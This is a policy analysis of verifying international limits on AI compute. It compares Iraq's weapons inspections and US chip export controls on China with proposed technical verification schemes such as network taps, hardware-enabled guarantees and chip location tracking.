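One explanation for Iraq's obstruction is that inspections endangered Saddam himself. Coe and Vaynman treat Iraq as a severe case of the transparency–security trade-off. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

The sites inspectors most needed to see were also the most dangerous for Iraq to show them. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them, and an inspector would learn how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office hid the weapons programmes and also ran his personal security, so anyone who questioned its staff about the weapons would also learn about his protection. In recorded meetings, Iraqi officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would put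 the regime at risk. Nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to places like these.

This pattern is good evidence, because a government with no weapons left but a real fear of assassination would behave in just this way.

But Coe and Vaynman go too far in concluding that without this danger Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. The documents that officials tried to keep in September 1991 concerned a bomb, and Iraq denied for four years that it had ever had biological weapons. Exposing those secrets would have embarrassed Iraq even if every inspector had been neutral.

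### No hope of relief

*Sanctions with Inspectors* puts more weight on what Iraq thought it would get for cooperating. In August 1991, after ordering his weapons destroyed, Saddam complained to his advisers that the Americans had given nothing in exchange, "not even a piece of bread". In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, which it had rejected for two years, in the hope that sanctions would end at once, but they did not. Saddam later described his choice as sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them.

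He was largely right about American policy. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, said that Washington did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. In October 1998 Congress made it American policy to remove Saddam. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, said afterwards that its approach could work only if sanctions would end once Iraq disarmed, and that lifting them would have been too politically damaging for American leaders.

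The chapter rates each period by how credible and severe the threats were, how credible the promise of relief was, and whether Iraq made concessions.

| Period | Credibility of threat | Severity of threat | Credibility of relief | Concessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | High | High | High | Yes |
| 1991–93 | High | High | Medium | Yes |
| 1994 | High | High | Low | No |
| 1995 | High | Medium | Medium | Yes |
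| 1996–98 | High | Medium | Low | No |
| 2002 | Higher | High | Low | Yes |
| 2003 | Higher | Higher | Lower | No |

Iraq always faced a credible threat, so the threat's credibility cannot explain why it cooperated in some years and not others. The promise of relief fits its behaviour in six of the seven periods.

The ratings call for some caution because the same chapter proposes the theory and scores the cases. The rating for 1995 looks generous. That July, Saddam was threatening to end cooperation unless sanctions ended, and the August disclosures came because Kamil had fled with the secrets, not because sanctions relief had become more likely. The 2002 exception matters more, and the chapter concedes that its theory does not explain it.

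Fear of espionage explains where Iraq obstructed inspectors in the years when it let them into the country. Losing hope that sanctions would end better explains why it stopped cooperating altogether in August 1998, since most of the sites it then closed had nothing to do with Saddam's safety. Each motive strengthened the other. A ruler might risk letting strangers into his palace to end an embargo, but he has no reason to take even a small risk for nothing. After October 1998 the two motives are almost impossible to separate, because the United States openly wanted Saddam gone. Sanctions would last as long as he stayed in power, and anything inspectors learned about his guards might help to remove him.

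The United States had its own reason to keep sanctions in place. Lifting them would have rewarded Iraq for disarming, but it would also have removed Iraq's main reason to stay disarmed. Coe and Vaynman cite the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, which found that Iraq planned to resume its weapons programmes once sanctions ended.

Because Iraq destroyed its weapons secretly in 1991, it was harder to prove later that they were gone. A week before he expelled the inspectors, Saddam told his colleagues that Iraq had nothing left, "not even one screw". He was telling the truth about the weapons, but his officials had destroyed the records that could have proved it. A government that secretly dismantled an illegal cluster of AI chips before joining a treaty could also find itself unable to prove it had done so. A compute treaty should therefore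 give states a reason to declare such chips and let inspectors watch them being scrapped.

### When pressure works

American pressure on China was much milder than that on Iraq, but it was better at getting inspectors in. The main difference seems to be what happened after the inspected side cooperated. A Chinese company that passed its check came off the Unverified List, sometimes within weeks, and other companies and the ministry could see that it had. One official in the bureau could order the removal. Iraq waited twelve years for sanctions to be lifted, which required the agreement of the Security Council, where two governments with vetoes insisted on complete disarmament first.

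The two-step rule also saves its harshest penalty, the Entity List, for last. The committee that adds companies to that list by majority vote can remove them only by unanimous vote, so a listed company may doubt that a check would get it removed. The threat of listing is probably more useful than the listing itself. France and Russia wanted to end sanctions on Iraq gradually as it complied, an approach closer to the Unverified List. That might also have eased Washington's fear of losing its leverage, since the Council could have kept some sanctions while inspectors watched what Iraq did next.

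Both cases suggest that pressure obtains lasting access when the inspected side believes it will be rewarded for cooperating. This fits both Schelling's point about assurance and the impasse over Iran's bombed sites. But two cases cannot prove it, especially when they differ in so many other ways. A half-day visit to a Chinese company that bought a laser exposes very little, while inspectors in Iraq wanted access to the president's residences. China may have accepted the checks because they were nearly harmless, and it might have refused much more intrusive ones whatever the reward.

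A compute regulator could still borrow the structure of the two-step rule. States that supply advanced chips could delay deliveries to a company whose inspection was overdue, then resume them automatically when inspectors had finished, without another political decision. The penalty would need to fall on companies with enough influence to sway their government. The American chip rule of November 2026 goes further and threatens consequences for countries that tolerate evasion (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). A government under such a threat would also want to know how to end the penalties.

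Threats can sometimes get inspectors in even when the host expects no reward. Iraq gave way to the threat of attack in November 1998 and again in November 2002, when it made what Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, recalled as an "almost frantic" effort to produce evidence and witnesses. By then it had nothing left to hide, so it risked little by cooperating, and it may have hoped to delay the war. The first concession lasted about a month and the second about four months. That might be enough time to count the chips in a data centre, but inspectors would have to keep coming back to check a limit on how companies use them.

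## Whether technology can reduce the need for access

Inspectors could visit a data centre less often if devices inside it did some of the checking. A device might also reveal less than a human inspector would, because two governments can agree in advance what it may report. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several such systems for AI computing, which differ mainly in whose equipment each government would have to trust.

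### Three classes of method

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the cooperation each one needs. The methods are meant to detect data centres that exceed a treaty's limits and training runs that break a limit or have no licence. A state can use some of them from outside, without the suspected state's approval. Others require that state to permit a visit. The rest depend on rules about chip design, so the main chip manufacturers have to take part.

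| Class | Chips | Sites | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching from outside | Rough totals from customs and purchase records | Large sites, from their heat, cooling and power supply | An upper limit from power use, or a tip from an insider |
| Access by permission | A count on site, and the output of chip factories | Size and layout | Interviews, documents and perhaps code |
| Rules built into hardware | Regular reports of each chip's location | Places where many chips gather | Automatic reports of forbidden use |

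Monitoring without access works best on large buildings. Commercial satellites can show details less than a metre across, and infrared images can reveal the heat of thousands of chips. A surge in chip imports beyond what a country's declared sites need would also be suspicious. These signs are weaker if a state makes its own chips or spreads them over many small sites.

Power use gives only an upper limit on how much training a site could have done. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. It does about 2.9 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, so a run of 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, takes about 970 megawatt-hours. A 20-megawatt site uses that much electricity in two days. Someone who knew exactly how much electricity the site used in a month could work out that it had done at most about 15 such runs,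 but the site might have done none and used the electricity to run models for customers.

A chip looks the same after a forbidden training run as before it, which limits what inspectors can learn by visiting a site. Wasil and colleagues think that inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity to detect such a run during a visit. Relying on these logs would still require inspectors, because somebody has to check that the chips in the building are the ones reporting.

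Under hardware rules, a government also consents earlier, when the chips are bought rather than when inspectors ask to enter the country. If every country that makes advanced chips required them to report their location, a buyer's government could object only by keeping those chips out.

### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, combines methods from all three classes. It covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months. A treaty partner would need to know that the host had described its declared work truthfully and that the resulting AI systems had the required properties, such as passing a safety test. It would also need to know that no chips in known data centres were doing undeclared work and that there were no hidden data centres.

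Baker and colleagues drew on 18 interviews with experts and found six largely independent ways to get this assurance.

| Layer | How it works | What the two sides must trust or agree on | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they do, for confidential analysis | The chips' designers and factories | Some versions are common, but severe security problems remain |
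| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Devices that both sides have vetted | Could fit existing chips, though the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar sensors estimate total use, and trusted chips repeat part of the declared work | The sensors, and a separate trusted cluster | Technical problems remain unsolved |
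| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in private | Safe ways for staff to report | Ready to set up, with unclear results |
| Interviews | Interviewers look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Access to staff, and limits on lie detection | Simple and familiar, with unclear results |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Other countries' faith in an agency's account | In use in other fields, with unclear results |

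Each complete layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so verification could survive the loss of one layer unless the same weakness defeated several at once. A government that frightened its engineers into silence might defeat both whistleblowing and interviews. Security features and taps could also fail together if they used parts from the same compromised factory.

Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They found a plausible way to address every difficulty they identified, but engineers have not yet built or stress-tested many of the devices. The layers that depend on people could give some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues don't estimate when the technical layers will be ready, which they say will depend on investment, pilot projects and attempts to break the designs.

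They also warn that verification could leak secrets or concentrate power. They are particularly worried about a device that can both check a chip and switch it off, and they suggest that several parties should have to approve any such action.

### Hardware-enabled guarantees and the Oxford scheme

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that would combine checking and enforcement. A small extra processor would sit beside each AI chip, inside the same tamper-resistant case. It would monitor the chip and apply rules the parties had agreed on, such as a limit on the size of a training run. It could then confirm that the chip had followed a rule, without revealing the AI system or its data. The design would be public so that each government's engineers could study it, and the parties could update the rules as AI changed.

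Even if the design is public, governments would still have to settle who makes the device. A government would have to trust that the factory followed the published plans and that nobody had opened the case since. Updates are a harder problem, because whoever approves new rules can decide what another country's chips may do. The strongest versions would also require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chip, so they would do little about the millions of chips already in use.

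*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford University, proposes a scheme that relies less on the chips themselves. It combines monitoring devices with a data centre that both sides have verified. The devices would do only a few simple things, which would make them easier for a suspicious government to examine. The complicated analysis would take place in the jointly verified centre, which could check a sample of the host's work without revealing the host's secrets to the other side.

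The two governments would have to agree on where to put this centre, who would build and guard it, and what results could leave it. They would also have to trust the processors inside, since checking a modern AI system takes powerful chips. The scheme reduces the hardware that both sides must trust from every AI chip in the country to the contents of one building and some simple devices. But that building would hold samples of a leading AI company's most valuable work, and both governments would have good reason to want spies in it.

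### A design for rivals that do not trust each other's chips

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft posted online, assumes that rivals will never agree on a processor they both trust. It notes that nuclear researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In the draft's design, each government therefore relies only on its own computers, and both governments inspect the simpler parts that connect the computers.

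1. The host groups its AI chips into units, and all data going into or out of a unit passes through monitored links.
2. A glass splitter copies the light in each link to a network tap, a simple device that turns the data into hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. Anyone who has the data can recompute the hash, but nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the data.
3. The hashes go to the inspecting side. The host sees the same hashes and recomputes them, to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else.
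4. The host keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce it, along with a list of what each stretch of data was.
5. The inspecting side picks some hashes at random. The host must put the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside its own facility. If the data is missing or produces a different hash, the host has failed the check.
6. Each side's own computer compares the data with the hashes, then has ordinary AI chips repeat the work. These chips do not know what answer the host claims, so a compromised chip cannot simply copy it.
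7. Software checks whether the work broke a rule, for example by using an unapproved AI system. The result goes out only if the two sides' computers agree, and normally reveals just that the sample passed.

Under this system, the inspecting side never sees the host's data, and it can catch a large project by checking a tiny share of the work. If it samples one piece of work in 10,000, and a secret project needs 50,000 pieces, the chance of missing all of them is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. A project that needed only 1,000 pieces would go undetected about nine times in ten. These figures hold only if all the work passes through a tap and the software correctly identifies forbidden work.

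Training is harder to monitor than everyday use, which is a serious gap in the design for a treaty that limits training. A few hundred chips can answer customers' questions by themselves, so the taps need to record only what enters and leaves that small unit. A large training run may link all the chips in a data centre, so the taps would have to surround the whole cluster or copy far heavier traffic between its parts.

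Errors could also be mistaken for cheating, because the system would screen millions of pieces of work a day and a faulty memory chip can produce a mismatch. Accepting every mismatch as a fault would give the host an excuse for cheating, but treating them all as cheating would soon make the treaty collapse over false alarms. The two governments would need to agree on how to investigate a mismatch and how much more the host must reveal at each stage. They would also need to limit the number of faults, because a computer could be rigged to fail as a way of leaking a "yes" or "no" about the data it had handled.

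*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sets engineering targets for a system that would use off-the-shelf parts, cost less than 10% (ideally less than 1%) as much as the hardware it monitors, and take weeks or months to install. The design is still at the planning stage, and laboratories cannot yet try to break it.

The system also needs extensive physical access, even though its output is small. Somebody has to continuously watch the perimeter, the cables to the taps, who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. Sensors have to detect radio or sound signals that could carry data around the taps. Inspectors from both sides have to examine the splitters and other simple parts from time to time, and may have to take some to a laboratory. The draft suggests cameras, sensors or vetted guards from different backgrounds, who would watch each other. Two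 governments that distrust each other's chips would therefore have to agree on how to guard one of their most sensitive buildings over the long term.

### Inspections in place of unfinished technology

Scher and Thiergart of MIRI argued in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that physical inspections can substitute for technology that is not ready. Inspectors can count chips in person if there is no way to verify their location remotely. They can also stay in the building, read its records and question its staff if no network tap can monitor what a cluster is doing. Governments that urgently wanted an agreement would therefore not have to wait for the technology.

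This works best between governments that trust each other's restraint, so it helps least where a treaty is most needed. In Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, immature technology raises the minimum openness that a treaty needs, while distrust lowers the maximum that a host will accept. Friendly states could tolerate resident inspectors until better devices were ready, but hostile states could accept only checks that reveal very little, which depend most on unfinished technology.

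Distrust also delays the technology. A government will not rely on a tap until its own experts have tried to defeat it, but it may not want to show a rival how good those experts are. If they find a weakness, the government could also keep quiet and exploit it later. Public competitions to break the designs would help, since companies and universities could report flaws without revealing what intelligence agencies know. But a government still would not know which flaws its rival had found in secret.

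### China's questions about the H20

China has already questioned the security of AI chips from a rival country. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip the company was selling there. The regulator demanded documents about the risk of a backdoor, a hidden way for an outsider to get into the chip or control it. It claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia had "mature tracking and location and remote shutdown technologies", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025).

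An Nvidia spokesperson denied the regulator's accusation, saying the company's chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025). The regulator gave no technical evidence when it made the accusation, and no public finding seems to have followed.

Nvidia probably could not have proved its innocence anyway. Researchers have shown that someone in a chip factory could sabotage a processor in a way that is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. If a company hands over its designs, the buyer still has to trust that the chips match them.

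The regulator also had a more concrete reason for concern. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill to make the Commerce Department require location checks on export-controlled AI chips. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, mentioned the bill in its report on the summons. Because the proposal was public, China could object without having found a secret device.

In September the regulator told companies including Alibaba to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). China also quietly blocked sales of the H20, which Washington had approved. Tech Newsday's *Chinese customs blocks Nvidia's H200 imports, sources say* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen to zero.

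Beijing probably had motives besides security. China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and an alleged backdoor is a convenient reason to keep out a competitor. The companies seemed much less worried, ordering more than two million of the H200, a faster Nvidia chip, when Nvidia had only about 700,000 in stock.

Beijing's plan for the H200 suggests that the fear was at least partly real. In January 2026 it reportedly intended to let private companies buy the chip for commercial use but to bar the armed forces, government agencies, state-owned enterprises and critical infrastructure from doing so (The Decoder, 2026). A government that cared only about protecting its chip industry would have had little reason to treat these buyers differently. That month, however, Chinese customs reportedly received orders to block the H200 altogether, and Tom's Hardware suggested that Beijing was trying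 to balance its companies' need for advanced chips against its wish for self-sufficiency.

By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 under licence and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had still earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips. Some Chinese buyers also want the advanced chips enough to smuggle them in. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang acknowledged the smuggling to senators on 3 December.

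### American bills to track chips

The Chip Security Act, the bill that Chinese state media mentioned, has since advanced in Congress. The House version passed the Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from the office of Bill Huizenga, the Republican who introduced the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed it and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

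The bill would allow checks through facility inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who trained as a physicist, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could track chips, though they put nothing in writing.

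A regulator could work out the maximum distance to a chip by sending it a message from a computer at a known place and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message must travel both ways, so a chip that replies over a cable within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because a busy network can also cause delays. The test also cannot show what the chip is doing, or who is renting it from another country.

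Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March version of the bill counted "periodic on-site audits" as a security mechanism. The Commerce Department could therefore meet the requirement with visits and no new technology in the chips. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that a buyer who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips around to deceive them, and that the department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Both criticisms seem fair, and nuclear inspectors use short notice to make such deception harder.

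In July 2026 lawmakers proposed adding the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December, Political Wire reported. His was the last approval needed to add them, according to Faisal. The text released on 8 December would require businesses to track their chips and ban exports of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The House had not yet voted on the bill.

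On 30 November, before any law required it, Nvidia announced that certain cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products so that the Commerce Department can audit them. The software was optional when Nvidia first described it a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. A program on the customer's machines sends data to a cloud service, and Nvidia uses its own service to confirm that each chip is genuine.

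Customers know about Fleet Intelligence and have to install it, so it is not the backdoor that China alleged. But a Chinese official would find little to trust, because an American company makes the chip, writes the software and runs the service that confirms the results, and the audits are for an American agency. A smuggler could also leave the software off, although the regulator might notice that some chips had never reported. Huang conceded in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that no company could stop smuggling on its own.

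The United States is similarly suspicious of Chinese hardware. The same defence bill would keep Chinese vehicles out of the country until at least 2042, after an earlier rule cited the risk of drivers' data reaching China. If the US government will not allow Chinese cars on its roads, it is unlikely to allow Chinese-made monitors in its largest AI data centres.

Export controls are a harsh test of whether rivals can accept each other's hardware, because the seller's government gets all the information and the buyer gets only the chip. A treaty could give both sides the same devices, the same rights to examine them and the same data. The dispute is therefore good evidence against systems that one country makes and runs alone, but much weaker evidence about systems like the low-trust design, in which each government checks the results on its own computers.

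### Installing and maintaining the devices

If such a system worked, inspectors would learn little more than whether a training run was within the limit. That would ease the fears that led the British Admiralty to reject inspections between the wars. A host state that deeply distrusted its rivals might accept such inspections, even if it would never let them read its records.

Somebody would still have to enter the building to install the taps. In a large data centre, foreign technicians could spend weeks working among the machines the host most wants to protect. The host could install the taps itself, but inspectors would then need to check the cabling and search for chips that the taps did not cover. Either way, the host would have to give the most intrusive access before the system had built up any trust.

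Inspectors would have to keep returning, because chips fail and companies replace whole clusters every few years with faster ones that send data in new ways. Each change could leave some chips outside the taps. A new kind of AI might also need new rules and software, which both governments would have to approve. If relations had worsened since they signed the treaty, a routine upgrade could cause the kind of dispute that delayed the X-ray machine at Votkinsk.

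A host that changed its mind could unplug the taps or refuse to let anyone repair them. The other side would know almost at once, because the hashes would stop arriving. By contrast, a government can postpone an inspection visit for months by blaming visas or flight permits. Early warning of a refusal could be very valuable to a regulator with a penalty ready, but technicians would still need the host's permission to enter and reconnect the taps.

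## What a compute regulator can inspect today

Someone has to let inspectors into a data centre, whether they come to count chips or to reconnect a network tap. How easily a compute regulator could arrange access at the end of 2026 depends on where the data centre is. The table compares four relationships by how much the two sides trust each other and what the regulator could do if it were refused.

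| Relationship | Trust | Means of enforcement | Realistic inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home | Matters less, because the regulator can compel access | Warrants, fines and police | Chip counts, power and customer records, and interviews with staff, once a law allows them |
| A partner state that depends on the regulator's chips | Fairly good, but the partner has no matching right to inspect | Refusing licences and stopping deliveries | Visits by appointment, reports on where chips are, and audits of who rents them |
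| The United States and China | Friendly leaders, but low trust in compliance and in restraint | Export controls, or a threat to abandon limits | None inside data centres, apart from visits the host offers; incident notices, satellites and end-use checks on American goods |
| A body of many states | Varies from one pair of members to another | Votes that powerful members can block or ignore | Voluntary declarations, and visits to sites that members offer |

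These ratings are judgements, since hardly anyone has tried to inspect compute.

### At home

Relations between states hardly matter when a regulator inspects data centres in its own country. With the right law, officials could enter a site, count the chips and compare the total with purchase records and electricity bills. The visit would still expose company secrets. But a court can punish an official who leaks them, while a host state can do little about a foreign inspector who has left the country.

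The United States does not yet have such a law for advanced AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a system that depends on companies' cooperation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, knows more about testing advanced AI than any other civilian agency. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their systems, but it issues no licences and cannot stop a release. An executive order of June 2026 encourages but does not require developers to give the government access to certain systems for up to 30 days before release, so that agencies can test the systems' hacking abilities against a classified benchmark.

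The Asia Society calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap". The officials who know how to test AI systems cannot require anything of the companies, and the officials with that power lack the technical knowledge. The Asia Society finds a similar gap in China, where several ministries, the security services and the armed forces share responsibility but no agency clearly has the job of evaluating the most advanced systems.

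The four views of inspections explain little about this problem. Two governments could trust each other, agree on penalties and protect their secrets, and still lack qualified inspectors.

Inspecting compute should need less of this scarce expertise, at least at first. A technician can count chips and read a power meter without being able to judge how dangerous an AI system is. A government could therefore start with a domestic register of large data centres and a small team to check it, and add experts once it wants to know what the chips are doing.

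One American programme suggests that companies will give officials access to valuable systems under the right conditions. Since April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has worked with national laboratories to test whether Anthropic's AI systems have knowledge that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The tests take place in a Top Secret environment, and the agency and Anthropic have also developed software to detect dangerous nuclear requests. Anthropic could trust the agency not to exploit its access because the agency does not sell AI systems, but a foreign inspectorate would find it harder to establish that trust.

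### In a partner state that depends on the regulator's chips

A government that controls the supply of chips can make inspection a condition of sale. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved exports to two Gulf companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met strict security and reporting requirements. The department's announcement did not explain the requirements or mention any right for US officials to visit the data centres. US officials may know exactly what they can inspect, but a third country worried about these chips would get little reassurance from terms it has not seen.

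The American rule of 19 November 2026 still requires licences for sales to a group of states that includes both countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains that it also requires licences for advanced AI chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on to China. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but the exporter must report those sales.

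The rule also restricts remote use. A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may be able to rent one over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia. BIS (2026), the bureau that makes the end-use checks in China, says it designed the rule to stop companies getting around the shipment limits in this way. A supplier now needs a licence to send chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or has a parent company headquartered, in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

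The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 760 of them could reach the 10²⁴-operation ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty in about 38 days. A regulator enforcing that treaty would have to watch much smaller customers than the American rule covers.

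An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work among several data centres that function as one, because the rule adds them together. The rule also applies when an operator buys chips for other customers and later rents them to Chinese customers.

Counting chips would not reveal who was renting them. Inspectors would need contracts, payment records and network logs, and would sometimes have to trace a customer through several shell companies to its parent. The bureau has few officers abroad, so it would probably have to rely on operators' own reports and visit a few sites to check those reports.

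The rule may discourage honest reporting. Operators that already provide Chinese customers with more than the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". To apply, they must reveal their existing business, and Morrison Foerster notes that the rule makes "contestable" claims about whether some past arrangements were legal. An operator that fears punishment for last year's contracts may choose not to declare them, much as Iraq chose to destroy its weapons in secret. The bureau could get a more complete register if it promised not to punish past business that operators declared by the deadline.

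The threat to stop the next delivery works best while a data centre is still installing chips, though most operators will want newer ones within a few years. It also depends on the partner having no other supplier. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind". If he is right, the United States will keep this advantage for some time.

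The United States can ask to inspect a data centre in Abu Dhabi, but the UAE has no right to count the chips in Virginia. The INF Treaty gave both sides the same inspection rights, so each had a reason to keep the inspections going. A partner that admits inspectors only because it needs chips may reconsider when it can buy them elsewhere.

### Between the United States and China

The presidents of the United States and China met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In September they agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

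The US proposed the incident channel on 20 September at talks in Manhattan, where Bessent suggested that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to US trade representative Jamieson Greer, the talks did not cover export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Beijing had sought to discuss those controls more consistently than any other topic.

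Within a week the two governments had announced both the dialogue and the channel. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls the first the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House did not define an "incident". Until the two governments agree on a definition, either could stay silent about a serious accident and claim that it did not qualify.

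The next exchange was due by November. Bessent said beforehand that the two countries would share methods of testing AI systems and set up a direct line for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the presidents met on 19 November, he announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention this agreement, but it reports that Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control and that the two sides will draw up an action plan for their relationship. Neither this account nor Bessent's reported remarks mention a session of the AI dialogue.

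The military agreement extends one made in Lima in 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Inspectors could do very little to check either promise. They cannot establish by visiting a command centre whether its officers would wait for a human decision during a war, and a software update could make any finding out of date overnight. Inspectors can count chips, but the two governments have kept them out of the talks.

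Relations were friendly in November, at least between the presidents. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes them hugging at the airport and quotes Trump telling Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". An inspection system would have to keep working after both men leave office. An earlier AI dialogue, which met in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the American presidency changed hands. The Asia Society mainly blames its staffing, because general diplomats ran it without the agencies that had technical knowledge of advanced AI or authority over it.

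The same analysis predicts that the new talks will take at least a year or two to produce much. It predicts a mixture of technical exchanges, political supervision and narrow confidence-building measures, probably starting with cyberattacks and the misuse of biology, rather than a single arms control treaty. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he describes as modest and pragmatic. The name suggests that each country would work on the safety of its own systems.

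For now, neither country is likely to let the other's inspectors check its most important data centres. Each can still watch the other's construction by satellite, and American officials can keep making end-use checks in China. The two governments could also compare testing methods on AI systems that anyone can download, without either showing the other its best work.

More ambitiously, each state could invite the other to a data centre that the host chooses. Like the presidential visits between Argentina and Brazil, these visits would build more trust in the other side's restraint than in its compliance. They would also give both bureaucracies some practice with visas, escorts and equipment.

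### Leverage and goodwill

American chip controls could help get inspectors into Chinese data centres, or they could damage the relations that inspections need. McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, does not expect Beijing to negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and argues that only a narrow dialogue combined with "maximum pressure" through export controls can change its calculations.

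China's foreign ministry called the rule on remote use "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But Xi met Trump two days later, on the day the rule took effect. China evidently values the talks for other reasons, and trade is an obvious one. It may yet retaliate, since the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

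The export controls may still hinder inspections, even though the meeting went ahead. They give Beijing good reason to think that Washington would use anything it learned about Chinese computing to hold China back. If inspectors listed the chips in a Chinese data centre, American export-control officials could use the list to find shortages to exploit. The controls may therefore reduce Beijing's trust in American restraint even while the presidents get on well.

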